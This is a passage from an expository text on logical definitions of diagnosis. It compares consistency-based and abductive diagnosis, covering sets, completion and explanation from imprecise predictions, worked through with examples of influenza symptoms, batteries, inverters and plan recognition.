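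A covering set that is too small leaves the doctor with hypotheses that better use of the model would have excluded, while one that is too large can exclude the true diagnosis. Adding an observation to OBS+ means assuming that the model connects the actual cause to that observation, and the model may lack that connection. An empty covering set never excludes the true diagnosis if the system model and the observations are correct, because true statements cannot contradict one another.

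Sometimes the bet has obviously failed. If the patient also has a rash, which no rule in the model produces, no diagnosis explains a covering set that includes the rash. The doctor at least learns that something is missing from the model. The doctor can still explain the thirst and the pain by leaving the rash out of the covering set, which restores the earlier counts of 12, 7, 4 and 3. The case of the diabetic patient is more dangerous because the method returns a wrong answer that looks like a successful explanation.

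The guideline also keeps diagnosticians from choosing the covering set to suit the hypothesis they prefer, which would let any consistent hypothesis pass. A doctor who favors "sport", for example, could put only muscle pain in the covering set and leave out thirst because sport doesn't explain it. The guideline bases the choice on the completeness of the model instead, so a doctor who believes that the model lists all the causes of thirst must require "sport" to explain thirst too.

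### Explaining only what is abnormal

A common intermediate choice is to put all the abnormal findings in OBS+ and leave the normal ones out. Lucas gives this as an example of how one framework can combine reasoning from normal behavior with reasoning from faults. The diagnostician fixes the rule in advance, but which observations go in OBS+ depends on the case. If no finding is abnormal, OBS+ is empty and the method only checks consistency. If every finding is abnormal, the method is fully abductive.

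This suits medicine, where a list of everything normal about a patient with influenza would be very long. Lucas notes that normal findings are less useful for diagnosis because an abnormal state is often causally related to a large number of them. The consistency condition is still enough to ensure that a normal blood pressure can count against a disease that would have raised it.

The rule requires a way to tell which findings are abnormal. For a device, the technician can use the system model to derive the outputs it would have if every component worked, then compare them with the readings. A model that contains only rules from diseases to symptoms can't be used to predict normal findings this way, so the doctor needs a separate list of them.

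The device with three multipliers and two adders illustrates what the rule allows and excludes. Its first adder outputs 10 instead of 12, and its second correctly outputs 12. Suppose each component can have either a known fault, which makes its output 2 too low, or an unknown fault, which allows any output because the model has no rule for it.

| Hypothesis (all other components normal) | First adder | Second adder | Covers the 10? | Covers the 12? |
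|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1 has the known fault | 10 | 12 | yes | yes |
| Multiplier 1 has an unknown fault | open | 12 | no | yes |
| Multiplier 2 has the known fault, multiplier 3 an unknown one | 10 | open | yes | no |
| Multipliers 2 and 3 both have unknown faults | open | open | no | no |

If the covering set is empty, all four hypotheses pass, because all four are consistent with the readings. If it contains both readings, only the first passes. If it contains only the abnormal reading of 10, the first and third pass.

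The third is a doubtful explanation of the device's behavior. The known fault in multiplier 2 accounts for the 10, but it should also change the second adder's output, and the hypothesis doesn't imply the particular error in multiplier 3 that would cancel that change. A correct reading needs no explanation if everything upstream of it works, but here the hypothesis makes the correct reading surprising. A technician could exclude such coincidences by adding the 12 to the covering set, but would then miss a pair of faults that really do cancel if one of them is unknown.

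The rule about abnormal findings can also conflict with the guideline about completeness. If the first adder had shown 9, no hypothesis in this model would cover it. The known fault can occur in multiplier 1, multiplier 2 or adder 1, and each occurrence lowers the first reading by 2, so the known faults can produce only 10, 8 or 6. An unknown fault in multiplier 1 is consistent with the 9, but a technician who follows the rule has to reject that hypothesis because it does not cover the reading. Under the completeness guideline, the technician should instead leave the 9 out of the covering set, since the model evidently does not list every way the reading can go wrong.

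The conflict is greatest when the model describes only correct behavior, because such a model never entails a wrong reading. The rule therefore works best with a model that describes faults well.

Lucas also warns that the shared definition covers sentences with entirely different meanings. In an abductive model, an arrow usually runs from a disorder to a symptom. When the definition is used with an empty covering set for consistency-based diagnosis of a device, the arrow runs from a component's normal state to a normal reading. He concludes that formal theories often lack conceptual clarity when applied to kinds of diagnosis they weren't designed for.

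### Changing what "covers" means

The spectrum varies which observations a diagnosis must entail, but keeps the notion of entailment fixed. In *An extended spectrum of logical definitions for diagnostic systems*, ten Teije and van Harmelen (1994) propose a more general definition with six parameters. They argue that suitable values for these parameters can describe many very different diagnostic systems.

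Lucas describes three of the choices that their framework leaves open: which observations a diagnosis must cover and which it need only be consistent with, what relation counts as covering, and what relation decides consistency. Ordinary entailment can serve for both relations, which brings the definition back to the spirit of the original spectrum, but a diagnostician can also use a weaker relation.

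One candidate is approximate entailment, which Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli developed to reduce the computation needed for logical reasoning. It applies the ordinary rules of truth only to a chosen set of basic statements. In one version, any other basic statement can be both true and false. Everything that follows in this version also follows in ordinary logic, but some conclusions of ordinary logic no longer follow.

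In the influenza model, suppose that "fever" is outside the chosen set, so it can be both true and false. The rule "influenza → fever" holds because fever is true, and the rule "fever → thirst" holds even without thirst because fever is also false. Influenza therefore no longer covers thirst. A method that uses this relation for covering may reject good diagnoses, but it will not treat a hypothesis as covering something it doesn't actually entail.

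A second version makes the opposite error, keeping all ordinary consequences but allowing false ones. It counts both a statement outside the chosen set and its negation as untrue. If "fever" is again outside the set, a patient with influenza cannot satisfy the rule "influenza → fever". The influenza hypothesis then contradicts the system model, and since anything follows from a contradiction, influenza "covers" both a rash and the absence of one.

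In ordinary logic, a hypothesis that is consistent with the system model is also consistent with everything it entails, so it cannot contradict an observation it covers. Under a weaker relation, a hypothesis can cover an observation and still be inconsistent with it, so the relation for consistency needs separate attention. Lucas considers the extended framework more flexible than the original, but says that suitable definitions of the two relations are hard to find.

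Ten Teije and van Harmelen later used approximate entailment to define approximate forms of diagnosis in *Exploiting domain knowledge for approximate diagnosis* (1997). They used a small example about a car to show how various diagnostic strategies could exploit these forms.

Even with these additions, some diagnostic systems fit the framework poorly. Programs like MYCIN use rules to derive disorders from findings, rather than deriving findings from an assumed disorder. Lucas judges the spectrum and its extension not very suitable for defining this kind of diagnosis. In 1997, he also thought it unclear whether general frameworks offered substantial theoretical or practical advantages over the established theories.

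Time adds further choices. If influenza causes fever only after a day or two, a doctor might require a diagnosis to explain the fever's occurrence but only to be consistent with its timing. Brusoni, Console and colleagues (1998), in *A spectrum of definitions for temporal model-based diagnosis*, extended the approach to systems whose behavior depends on time. They found that the definitions of a diagnostic problem and an explanation then involve different parameters, and they offered guidelines for choosing an approach to suit the application.

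## What must the system model contain for each notion, and when do the two agree?

In 1989 Poole argued that diagnosis has no single logical definition. He held that both standards can handle the same diagnostic tasks, but that each needs the knowledge about the system in a different form. A modeler therefore has to know which standard a program will use before writing the rules. In Poole's example, a technician measures 1.456 volts across two batteries in series, whose voltages add up.

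### Two batteries, with rules in both directions

A normal battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. Two normal ones would give between 2.4 and 3.2, so something is wrong. Suppose first that nobody knows how batteries fail. For consistency-based diagnosis, Poole writes rules that lead from the reading to a contradiction:

- If a battery is normal, its voltage is between 1.2 and 1.6.
- A battery has only one voltage at a time.
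- If the pair reads V, the two batteries have voltages that add up to V.

If battery 1 is normal, battery 2 must have a voltage between −0.144 and 0.256. No normal battery has a voltage in that range, so battery 2 is abnormal in that case. The same argument works with the batteries swapped, and the two diagnoses are "battery 1 is abnormal" and "battery 2 is abnormal".

Abductive diagnosis has to derive the reading, so the last rule must run in the opposite direction, such that if the two batteries have voltages V₁ and V₂, the pair reads V₁ + V₂. Each hypothesis also has to specify a voltage, because "normal" alone doesn't entail any particular reading. The model needs a rule for broken batteries too, since they also contribute to the reading. Without any knowledge of faults, that rule can only restrict a broken battery's voltage to at most 1.2 volts or at least 1.6.

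The reading then follows if only battery 1 is broken, if only battery 2 is broken, or if both are, for example at 0.7 and 0.756 volts. The consistency-based list leaves out the double fault only because it is restricted to minimal diagnoses. Poole considers it unfair to compare a method that has a preference for fewer faults with one that doesn't. Applying the same preference to the abductive list removes the double fault there too.

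Now suppose the technician knows of two faults. A flat battery gives more than 0.3 and at most 1.2 volts, and a shorted one gives 0. The technician can add up the ranges to find which combinations can produce the reading.

| State of the two batteries | Range of the reading, in volts | Fits 1.456? |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 2.4 to 3.2 | no |
| One normal, one flat | 1.5 to 2.8 | no |
| One normal, one shorted | 1.2 to 1.6 | yes |
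| Both flat | 0.6 to 2.4 | yes |
| One flat, one shorted | 0.3 to 1.2 | no |
| Both shorted | 0 | no |

For the abductive method, the modeler replaces the rule about broken batteries with two rules from causes to effects. A flat battery has a voltage in its range, which the hypothesis names, and a shorted battery has 0 volts. This gives three kinds of diagnosis:

- Battery 1 is shorted and battery 2 is normal, at 1.456 volts.
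- Battery 2 is shorted and battery 1 is normal, at 1.456 volts.
- Both are flat, at voltages that add up to 1.456.

The consistency-based method needs rules from effects to causes. A battery with more than 0.3 volts and at most 1.2 is flat, and a battery with 0 volts is shorted. If battery 1 is normal, battery 2 is between −0.144 and 0.256 volts, so it isn't normal, but these rules don't identify its fault. Poole therefore adds that every battery is normal, flat or shorted. Battery 2 can't be flat, because a flat battery gives more than 0.3 volts, so it must be shorted.

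Excluding a flat battery takes a rule from cause to effect. Poole doesn't list that rule in the consistency-based version of this example, but his general recipe for diagnosing faults this way includes one for every cause that always produces its effect, so the absence of the effect can eliminate the cause. A consistency-based model of faults therefore needs rules in both directions and a complete list of faults, while an abductive model needs only the rules from causes to effects.

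The result also depends on what the program assumes. Reiter's method assumes that components are normal wherever possible, so its only diagnoses are that one battery or the other is shorted. It misses the possibility that both are flat. Poole's remedy is to assume instead that each particular fault is absent. If neither battery is shorted, both must be flat. This adds a third diagnosis, so the list matches the abductive one.

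Each model must also account for measurement error in its own way. Suppose the meter can be off by anything less than 0.05 volts. An abductive model lets the program assume a particular error and has a rule that the meter shows the true voltage plus that error. A consistency-based model has a rule that the true voltage lies within 0.05 volts of the reading. Both models then allow one battery to be normal and the other flat. For instance, batteries of 1.201 and 0.302 volts add up to 1.503 volts, and an error of −0.047 volts brings the reading to 1.456.

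The direction of the rules has little effect on the amount of computation needed. A consistency-based program can work forward from the reading until it reaches a contradiction, and an abductive program can work backward from the reading to assumptions that would produce it. Poole found that the two programs search essentially the same space.

### When someone discovers a new fault

In another version of the example, someone may have put undersized batteries into the circuit by mistake, which give more than 0.5 volts and at most 0.8. The abductive model needs only one new kind of hypothesis, that a battery is small, and one rule giving its voltage range. For the reading of 1.456 volts, the program finds three more combinations: both batteries are small, or either battery is small and the other flat.

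In the consistency-based model, two existing sentences are now false. A battery at 0.7 volts need not be flat, and not every battery is normal, flat or shorted. The modeler has to add "small" to the list and divide the old range for flat batteries into three:

- Above 0.3 and up to 0.5 volts, the battery is flat.
- Above 0.5 and up to 0.8 volts, it is flat or small.
- Above 0.8 and up to 1.2 volts, it is flat.

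If the modeler left the old rules in place, the program would classify every small battery as flat. Poole concludes that having to assume complete knowledge makes it very hard to add new faults.

He also objects that the statement of completeness is usually false. People who build a diagnostic program work with the faults they know, but the consistency-based method requires them to state in the model that there are no others. An abductive model contains no such statement. The assumption is needed only when someone reads the program's output as a list of everything that could be wrong.

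In most large systems, the possible faults will be known for only some components, and Poole expected this knowledge to accumulate with experience. Consistency-based diagnosis can handle such systems if the program assumes normality as well as the absence of faults. The modeler then chooses, for each component, whether to restrict its possible faults or allow anything to go wrong. In an abductive model, a component without known faults needs a catch-all hypothesis that it gives some wrong value, which the modeler removes once the actual faults are known from experience.

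### Observations nobody anticipated

Suppose the technician also notices that battery 1 is hot. Neither model has a rule about heat, so no abductive hypothesis entails the heat, and the abductive method has no diagnosis for the reading and the heat together. The consistency-based method returns the same three diagnoses as before, because the heat contradicts none of them. Short circuits heat batteries, so the heat is evidence that battery 1 is shorted, but the consistency-based method does not use it.

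Poole objects that a consistency-based method can't detect when the model is inadequate to explain an observation. The abductive method does detect this, but it gives no answer to a technician who only wanted to know which battery to replace. One could let the program assume any observation it can't explain, but Poole finds such fixes unsatisfying. The technician can also leave the heat out of the covering set, as with the patient's rash, and recover the three diagnoses.

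The criticism doesn't apply to every surprising reading. A reading above 3.2 volts contradicts every combination of normal, flat and shorted batteries, so the consistency-based method has no diagnosis for it either. The contradiction depends on the statement that the list of faults is complete. Without that statement, the method would conclude that at least one battery is abnormal.

### Completing the list of causes

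Completion generalizes the complete list of battery faults. It adds to a system model the statement that the listed causes of each effect are the only ones. The technique comes from logic programming, where Keith Clark used it to justify treating a statement as false when a program fails to prove it.

In the influenza model, muscle pain has two rules, one from influenza with α₂ and one from sport. Completion adds that muscle pain occurs only if influenza and α₂ both hold or the patient has done sport. Lucas completes the other effects in the same way, which turns the model's five rules into four equivalences:

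- chills ↔ fever and α₁
- fever ↔ influenza
- thirst ↔ fever
- muscle pain ↔ (influenza and α₂) or sport

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The initial causes are not completed. No rule leads to influenza, so completing it would add the statement that influenza never occurs.

The patient has thirst and muscle pain but no chills. In the completed model, thirst requires fever, and fever requires influenza. Since the patient has a fever without chills, α₁ must be false. Muscle pain requires α₂ or sport. Of the 12 combinations of initial causes and assumption literals that were consistent before completion, three remain: influenza with α₂, influenza with sport, and influenza with both. These are the same three that cover thirst and muscle pain in the original model, so here a consistency check on the completed model replaces the covering condition.

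Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso (1991), in *On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction*, proved that this works for a broad class of models. They compared two definitions of abduction. One specifies what a hypothesis must entail, as the covering condition does. The other deduces the explanations from the completed model and the observations. In Lucas's version for this patient, the deduced formula is "(influenza and α₂) or (influenza and sport)". Strictly, the formula should also require α₁ to be false, because otherwise it allows three more combinations, all of which entail chills.

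The equivalence holds because, once a hypothesis settles which initial causes and literals hold, the equivalences in the completed model determine every effect in turn. An effect occurs exactly when the conditions of at least one of its rules hold. If an observed finding is consistent with the hypothesis, it must be one of the effects that occur, so the original rules derive it. The completed model also entails the absence of effects. For example, influenza without α₁ entails "no chills" in the completed model, while no hypothesis entailed it in the original model.

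This argument requires that the rules not be circular. Suppose fever causes dehydration, dehydration causes fever, and influenza also causes fever. The completed model allows a patient without influenza to have both fever and dehydration, since each is a listed cause of the other. "No influenza" is then consistent with the fever but doesn't entail it. Rules with negative conditions can even make the completed model contradictory. For example, completing the single rule "if not p, then p" gives "p if and only if not p". *Three-valued completion for abductive logic programs* (1994) proposes a completion with a third truth value, which solves some of the problems with the two-valued version that Console and colleagues used.

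Even where completion works, it requires a lot of knowledge. Konolige (1992), in *Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories*, compared abduction with a deductive method that adds similar closing statements and then minimizes the causes. He found that the deductive method is strictly stronger but needs full knowledge of causation in the domain. With the completed influenza model, a doctor can deduce influenza from a patient's thirst, whereas abduction only proposes influenza as a possible explanation.

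For the patient with untreated diabetes, this deduction is as wrong as the diagnosis the covering requirement produced, but the error is now in a sentence the modeler wrote down. Console and colleagues point out that their equivalence result makes some of abduction's hidden assumptions explicit.

### Models that predict exact values

Completion makes the two standards agree by adding sentences to the system model. Theseider Dupré describes a class of models that need no additions. Take one observable quantity, such as the output of a gate. For a given hypothesis and context, let S be the set of values that the system model allows for it, as narrow as the model can make it. Let O be the set of values compatible with the measurement, which contains a single value if the measurement is exact. The two standards can then be stated as follows:

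- The hypothesis is consistent with the observation if S and O have at least one value in common.
- The hypothesis covers the observation if every value in S is also in O.

A system model is fully predictive if, for every observable quantity, S contains exactly one value under every hypothesis and in every context. With such a model, the choice of OBS+, the set of observations that a diagnosis must cover, makes no difference.

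Let v be the only value in S. If the hypothesis is consistent with the observation, S and O share a value, which must be v. Every value in S is therefore in O, so the hypothesis covers the observation. Since this holds for each observation, a hypothesis that is consistent with all of them also covers all of them. Consistency-based diagnosis, abductive diagnosis and everything between them therefore select the same hypotheses.

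Theseider Dupré calls this result trivial, but few models meet the condition. A model that doesn't specify the output of an abnormal inverter fails it, because S then contains both 0 and 1. If "abnormal" instead means that the inverter's output is wrong in this case, S contains only one value. A system model that describes only correct behavior generally fails the condition when a hypothesis includes a broken component.

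A model can rarely meet the condition of predicting exactly one value for each observable quantity when those quantities are real numbers. For example, a flat battery's voltage can lie anywhere in a range, although a shorted battery's is exact. The condition is more realistic for digital circuits and for models that divide a quantity into a few qualitative values, such as "low", "normal" and "high". The model can be a set of equations instead of logical sentences, provided that the equations have exactly one solution for each observable quantity.

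The completed influenza model is also fully predictive if we treat each finding as a quantity with the values "present" and "absent". So for rules without circles, the same argument shows that the two notions agree after completion.

### Complete about causes or complete about consequences

Theseider Dupré calls a model backward complete if it contains all possible explanations of the observations, and forward complete if it specifies all the consequences of every hypothesis unambiguously. A fully predictive model is forward complete. To complete a model is to assert that it is backward complete. In the influenza example, this also makes the model forward complete, because a finding must be absent if none of its listed causes is present.

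Even if "normal", "flat" and "shorted" are the only possible states of a battery, the battery model doesn't specify the voltage of a flat one. The hypothesis that both batteries are flat is therefore consistent with 1.456 volts, but doesn't entail it unless the hypothesis also specifies their voltages.

The opposite combination can produce a wrong diagnosis with nothing to indicate that it is wrong. For example, the two inverters A and B are in series, with an input of 0 and a final output of 1, and the system model allows each inverter to be either normal or stuck at 0. Each state determines the inverter's output exactly, so the model is fully predictive.

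| Hypothesis | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 1 | 0 |
| A stuck at 0, B normal | 0 | 1 |
| A normal, B stuck at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the hypothesis that A is stuck at 0 gives the observed output, and it is the sole diagnosis under both standards. But suppose that A works correctly and sends a 1, and that B is shorted and passes the 1 straight through. The model doesn't include that fault, so both standards identify the wrong inverter as faulty. Their agreement shows that the model makes exact predictions, but it is no evidence that the model contains the true cause.

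### Do the equivalences refute Poole?

If every fault in a digital circuit has a definite effect, the same model works for both abductive and consistency-based diagnosis. Poole's conclusion that there may be no way to write down knowledge of a domain independently of how a program will use it is therefore too pessimistic for fully predictive models.

Outside that class, the equivalence results partly support him. He cites his own earlier finding that, for models of faults with findings that are either true or false, the two approaches need different knowledge but reach the same diagnoses. Reiter's treatment of set covering, which rewrites the rules, is an example. For a patient with a cough and a fever, the set-covering model lists what influenza, a cold and pneumonia can cause. As Lucas explains, Reiter's version instead has rules from findings to disorders, such as "cough → influenza or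 cold" and "fever → influenza or pneumonia", and assumes each disorder is absent unless this leads to a contradiction. Its minimal diagnoses are influenza alone and a cold with pneumonia, which are exactly the covers that contain no superfluous disorder.

Completion makes much of that rewriting mechanical. If the modeler writes only the battery rules that run from causes to effects, adds one for small batteries and then completes the model, the result implies that a battery at 0.7 volts is flat or small. Nobody has to revise the old ranges by hand, which answers a large part of the complaint that new faults are hard to add. Completion also derives one of the two rules for batteries in series from the other. Completing "if the batteries have V₁ and V₂, the pair reads V₁ + V₂" yields the consistency-based rule that a reading of V requires two voltages that add up to V.

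It also weakens the claim that rules in the two forms "do not mix well" and that combining them brings no advantage. A completed model combines them, and a program can apply either standard to it. In lecture slides on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2010) treat combining the directions as a legitimate option. A modeler can write rules only from causes to effects, then use abduction to explain observations and default reasoning to make predictions, or write rules in both directions and use a single method of reasoning for everything.

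The objection that the list of faults is usually incomplete is harder to answer. A program can generate the statement that no other causes exist, but the statement is false if the list is incomplete. Abductive diagnosis has an advantage here because its model contains only the causal rules, which can all be true even if some causes are missing. This advantage is limited in practice, because a technician who rejects every hypothesis that doesn't explain the reading is acting as if the list were complete.

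The equivalences help least with a device whose faults nobody knows, the case for which consistency-based diagnosis was designed. The model has no rules from faults to readings that could be completed, and it isn't fully predictive because a broken component may do anything. With the consistency-based method, the normal voltage range alone is enough to infer that at least one of the two batteries is abnormal. Explaining the 1.456 volts abductively requires a rule about what broken batteries do and a specific voltage for each battery. Poole thought that which method to use for a given domain was an empirical question that had received too little work, and that many people did not realize they had a choice.

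## Does a hypothesis explain a value if it predicts only a range?

A technician measures a battery at exactly 0.8 volts. Of the states in Poole's example, only "flat" fits, and most people would accept that the battery reads 0.8 because it is flat. But a flat battery can have any voltage above 0.3 and up to 1.2, so the reading doesn't follow from the hypothesis, and abductive diagnosis rejects "flat" even though no other state fits.

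In Theseider Dupré's terms, the prediction S is the range from 0.3 to 1.2 volts, and the observation O contains only 0.8. The two sets overlap, so "flat" is consistent with the reading, but "flat" doesn't cover the reading because S is not a subset of O. Only a hypothesis that predicts exactly 0.8 volts can cover an exact reading of 0.8.

### Why a better meter can make things worse

The result depends on the instrument as well as the battery. Suppose the technician starts with a tester whose warning light comes on at 1.2 volts or less, then uses a meter that can be off by up to 0.05 volts, and finally uses an exact meter.

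| Reading | Voltages it allows (O) | "Flat" | "Shorted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light on | 1.2 or less | covers it | covers it |
| 0.8, give or take 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.85 | consistent only | inconsistent |
| 0.8 exactly | 0.8 | consistent only | inconsistent |

When the only observation is the warning light, a short circuit and a flat battery both explain it. The better meters rule out a short circuit, which should strengthen the case for a flat battery, but a flat battery doesn't explain their readings.

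Theseider Dupré attributes this to the system model. He assumes that the battery itself behaves deterministically and has a definite voltage. The prediction is imprecise because the modeler has grouped many physical conditions under the word "flat", for lack of knowledge or for convenience.

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) describes the same difficulty for programs that infer people's plans from their actions. Suppose a program knows that people can get food by buying it at a supermarket, and it observes someone walking to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan entails going to some supermarket, but not that particular one. A modeler could write a version of the plan for each supermarket, but this still wouldn't entail that the person walks instead of driving. Kautz concludes that abduction works here only if the explanation can include almost any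 kind of extra assumption, such as that the person is walking, as long as the assumptions aren't so strong that they trivially imply the observation.

### Adding the missing detail to the hypothesis

Poole's abductive battery models avoid the problem because their hypotheses name a voltage. The hypothesis flat(b, V) means that battery b is flat and produces V volts, and one rule serves for every value of V:

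flat(b, V) → voltage(b, V) and 0.3 < V ≤ 1.2

The hypothesis flat(b, 0.8) entails the reading, while flat(b, 1.4) contradicts the rule. Drew McDermott argued that abductive reasoning has fatal flaws, and Poole replied that McDermott's problem came from not letting hypotheses include specific values like these.

Such hypotheses do not help with forecasting. If a normal battery reads 1.403 volts, "normal at 1.403 volts" explains the reading, but before the measurement nobody has a reason to choose 1.403 over 1.5. Poole notes that the best available prediction is a voltage between 1.2 and 1.6, which is what the consistency-based model also implies.

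The other drawback is the number of hypotheses. The two batteries in series read 1.456 volts. If both are flat, the first can have any voltage from 0.301 to 1.155, and the second makes up the rest. This gives 855 diagnoses if we count voltages in thousandths of a volt, whereas the consistency-based method gives one, "both are flat". Poole keeps the list short by reporting these diagnoses as a single class with a range for V.

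Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993), in *Interpretation As Abduction*, treat understanding a text as finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. They needed a way to explain statements more specific than anything their hypotheses entailed. In Theseider Dupré's illustration, a hypothesis entails that substance a is a fluid, but the fact to explain is that a is lubricating oil. All lubricating oil is fluid, and the modeler strengthens this rule into an equivalence:

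fluid(x) and etc(x) ↔ lube_oil(x)

The predicate "etc", short for "et cetera", stands for whatever distinguishes lubricating oil from other fluids. If the program assumes etc(a), it can derive that a is lubricating oil. The predicate works like an assumption literal in the influenza model, except that it stands for the effect happening to be of a particular kind.

As with assumption literals, one can object that this makes explanation too easy, here because it only restates the observation. Once the hypothesis establishes that a is a fluid, the equivalence makes etc(a) true exactly when a is lubricating oil. Similarly, "flat at 0.8 volts" is just "flat" combined with the reading. More generally, if a hypothesis H is consistent with an observation O, adding the assumption "if H, then O" keeps it consistent and makes it entail O. If a program can make such an assumption for every observation,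 the same underlying hypotheses meet the abductive and consistency-based standards.

Theseider Dupré regards this agreement as an advantage. He says that for imprecise models, consistency seems at first to give the correct diagnoses, and abduction can usually be adapted to give the same ones with a "better (at least for someone) notion of explanation". Hobbs and colleagues limit the assumptions by giving each one a cost and looking for the explanation with the lowest cost, a method they call weighted abduction. Kautz, commenting on an earlier version, objected that nobody had found a way to generate the costs automatically or a theoretical basis for combining them.

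### Accepting a vaguer prediction

Marie-Odile Cordier rejected value-carrying hypotheses in 1998 because their number could grow without limit. According to Theseider Dupré, she proposed that a hypothesis can explain an observation without entailing it, as long as the prediction is an abstraction of the observation. In terms of sets, this reverses the covering condition to O ⊆ S. The value 0.8 lies in the range for flat batteries, so "flat" explains it without further assumptions.

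With a less exact meter, the predicted and observed ranges may overlap without either containing the other. If a reading means the voltage is between 1.0 and 1.4 volts, part of that range is too high for a flat battery. For such cases Cordier introduced conditional explanation, which requires only that something more specific, here the range from 1.0 to 1.2 volts, fall under both the prediction and the observation. Theseider Dupré points out that this only requires the two ranges to intersect, which is the same as requiring them to be consistent.

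Even the stricter version, O ⊆ S, is equivalent to consistency when the reading is exact, because a set with one member either lies inside S or doesn't overlap it. It therefore accepts the uninformative hypotheses that the covering condition was meant to exclude. For example, if the model doesn't describe how an inverter behaves when it is broken, a broken inverter may output 0 or 1. Both values lie inside the set {0, 1}, so the hypothesis "abnormal" would explain either output.

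In *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation*, Besnard, Cordier and Moinard (2008) let a cause explain an observation more specific than its stated effect only if the modeler has written down both a causal statement, such as "flu causes a fever temperature", and a classification, called an is-a link, such as "39 degrees is a fever temperature". Flu then explains a temperature of 39 degrees, provided that nothing known rules out the two occurring together. They do not conclude that flu causes a temperature of 39 degrees, because the causal statement is only about fever temperatures in general.

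They also show that entailment, which was too strong a requirement for the battery, can be too weak. Suppose rain makes someone growl, and only living people growl. Rain then entails that the person is alive, but it doesn't explain why. In their system, rain doesn't count as an explanation because "growling implies being alive" isn't an is-a link.

The drawback is that the modeler has to choose the right level of generality for each causal statement. If the modeler wrote "an abnormal inverter causes an output" and classified 1 as an output, the abnormality would again be an empty explanation of the 1. Flu also explains a temperature of 41 degrees if the modeler classifies that as a fever, so the explanation gives no reason to expect one fever temperature over another.

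### Reasoning from the observation to the plan

Kautz's program instead takes the observed actions as premises, rather than deriving them, and uses closure assumptions similar to those in completion to deduce the plan behind them. "Walked to the A&P on Franklin Street" implies that the person went to a supermarket. If getting food is the only listed plan that includes a trip to a supermarket, the program concludes that the person is getting food. It doesn't have to derive the particular store, because the store is already in the premises.

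Kautz's main example has four possible plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. Someone gets a gun, which is a step only in hunting and in robbing a bank. Under the closure assumption that every step belongs to some listed plan, the person must be doing one or the other. The person then goes to a bank, which is a step in robbing it and in cashing a check. The two steps could still belong to separate plans, so Kautz adds the assumption that there are as few plans as possible. A bank robbery accounts for both steps, so the program concludes that the person is robbing the bank. If a robbery is ruled out, the program needs two plans and infers that the person is going hunting and cashing a check.

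A hypothesis may predict something more specific than what was observed. In Kautz's cooking example, the recipe for a pasta dish includes making a sauce, and the recipe for chicken marinara includes making marinara, a kind of sauce. Ordinary completion covers only recipes that list "make a sauce", so it would imply that anyone making a sauce is making pasta. Kautz's closure assumptions also cover recipes that list a particular kind of sauce.

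The method relies on complete knowledge. It recognises only plans already in its hierarchy, so if a person goes to the A&P to meet a friend, the program still concludes that the person is getting food. Kautz accepted this because a program that could build new plans by chaining actions together would have infinitely many to consider.

### A pump fault that predicts nothing definite

Some assumptions that make a prediction precise have more content than "etc". In Theseider Dupré's example, a pump fills a tank and a control system regulates the outflow. His model records only whether each quantity is above, at or below its expected value. If Δin and Δout are the departures of the two flows from their expected values, the level moves away from its expected course in the direction given by the sign of Δin − Δout.

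A pump fault makes Δin negative. At first the outflow is unchanged, so the model predicts that the level will fall below its expected course. The control system responds by reducing the outflow, which makes Δout negative too. The difference between two negative numbers can be negative, zero or positive, so the model no longer predicts whether the level will fall further below its expected course, stay the same distance below it, or start to recover.

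A numerical example shows how all three can happen. Suppose both flows should be 10 liters a minute and the fault reduces the inflow to 7, so Δin is −3.

| Outflow after the control system reacts | Δout | Δin − Δout | Gap between actual and expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 liters a minute | −2 | −1 | keeps growing |
| 7 liters a minute | −3 | 0 | stays the same |
| 6 liters a minute | −4 | +1 | shrinks |

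The pump fault is therefore consistent with every later trend but covers none of them. Suppose the technician sees the gap begin to shrink. Theseider Dupré looks for the least presumptive assumption that would predict this and finds |Δout| > |Δin|, which means the outflow has dropped by more than the inflow. That is, the control system is compensating for the fault. The assumption specifies no exact flow, so the model stays qualitative.

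By logic alone, assuming that the outflow dropped more is as much a restatement as "flat at 0.8 volts". Given that both flows have dropped, the model makes this assumption equivalent to "the gap is shrinking". Whatever the trend, one of the three possible relations between the flows entails it, so finding a suitable assumption is no evidence that the pump is at fault.

But the assumption is about the flows, which cause the change in level. A technician can check it with two flow meters, without looking at the level again. A more detailed model of the control system might also make the assumption unnecessary, by implying how far the outflow drops when the level is low. The assumption etc(a) can't be checked independently like this, because the model describes it only through its role in making a fluid a lubricating oil. "Flat at 0.8 volts" is hardly better, since the obvious way to check the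 number is to measure the voltage again. A hypothesis about the battery's remaining charge, with a rule relating charge to voltage, would be more like the pump example. Whether an added assumption explains anything thus depends on what it refers to and how someone could test it, neither of which determines whether it entails the observed value.

### Explanation as a change of belief

*Abduction as belief revision* (Boutilier and Becher, 1995) replaces entailment with a condition on belief. In the strong, "predictive" sense, a hypothesis explains an observation if someone who came to believe the hypothesis would also come to believe the observation. The paper models this with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, ordered from more to less normal. A person who adopts a hypothesis considers the most normal worlds in which it is true and believes whatever holds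 in all of them.

For example, a running sprinkler explains wet grass even though it doesn't entail it. Someone may have covered the lawn, but in the most normal worlds where the sprinkler is on, the lawn is uncovered and gets wet. If we learn that the lawn is covered, the explanation fails. An abductive model would have to include "the lawn is uncovered" in the hypothesis, along with the absence of every other exception.

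Their weaker "might" explanation requires the observation to hold in at least one of the most normal worlds where the hypothesis is true. In their example, Fred can shop at supermarket A, which is close, or at B or C, which are farther away. An observer expects him to choose A, but he goes to C. The explanation that he dislikes the service at A leads the observer to expect B or C, without favoring either, so his choice of C no longer contradicts what the observer expects.

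This account removes the need to list exceptions, but it doesn't by itself make predictions more precise. If all voltages between 0.3 and 1.2 are equally normal for a flat battery, "flat" is only a might explanation of 0.8 volts. If flat batteries of this make instead normally settle between 0.77 and 0.83 volts, "flat" predicts 0.8 to within the error of a meter that can be off by 0.05, even though other voltages remain possible.

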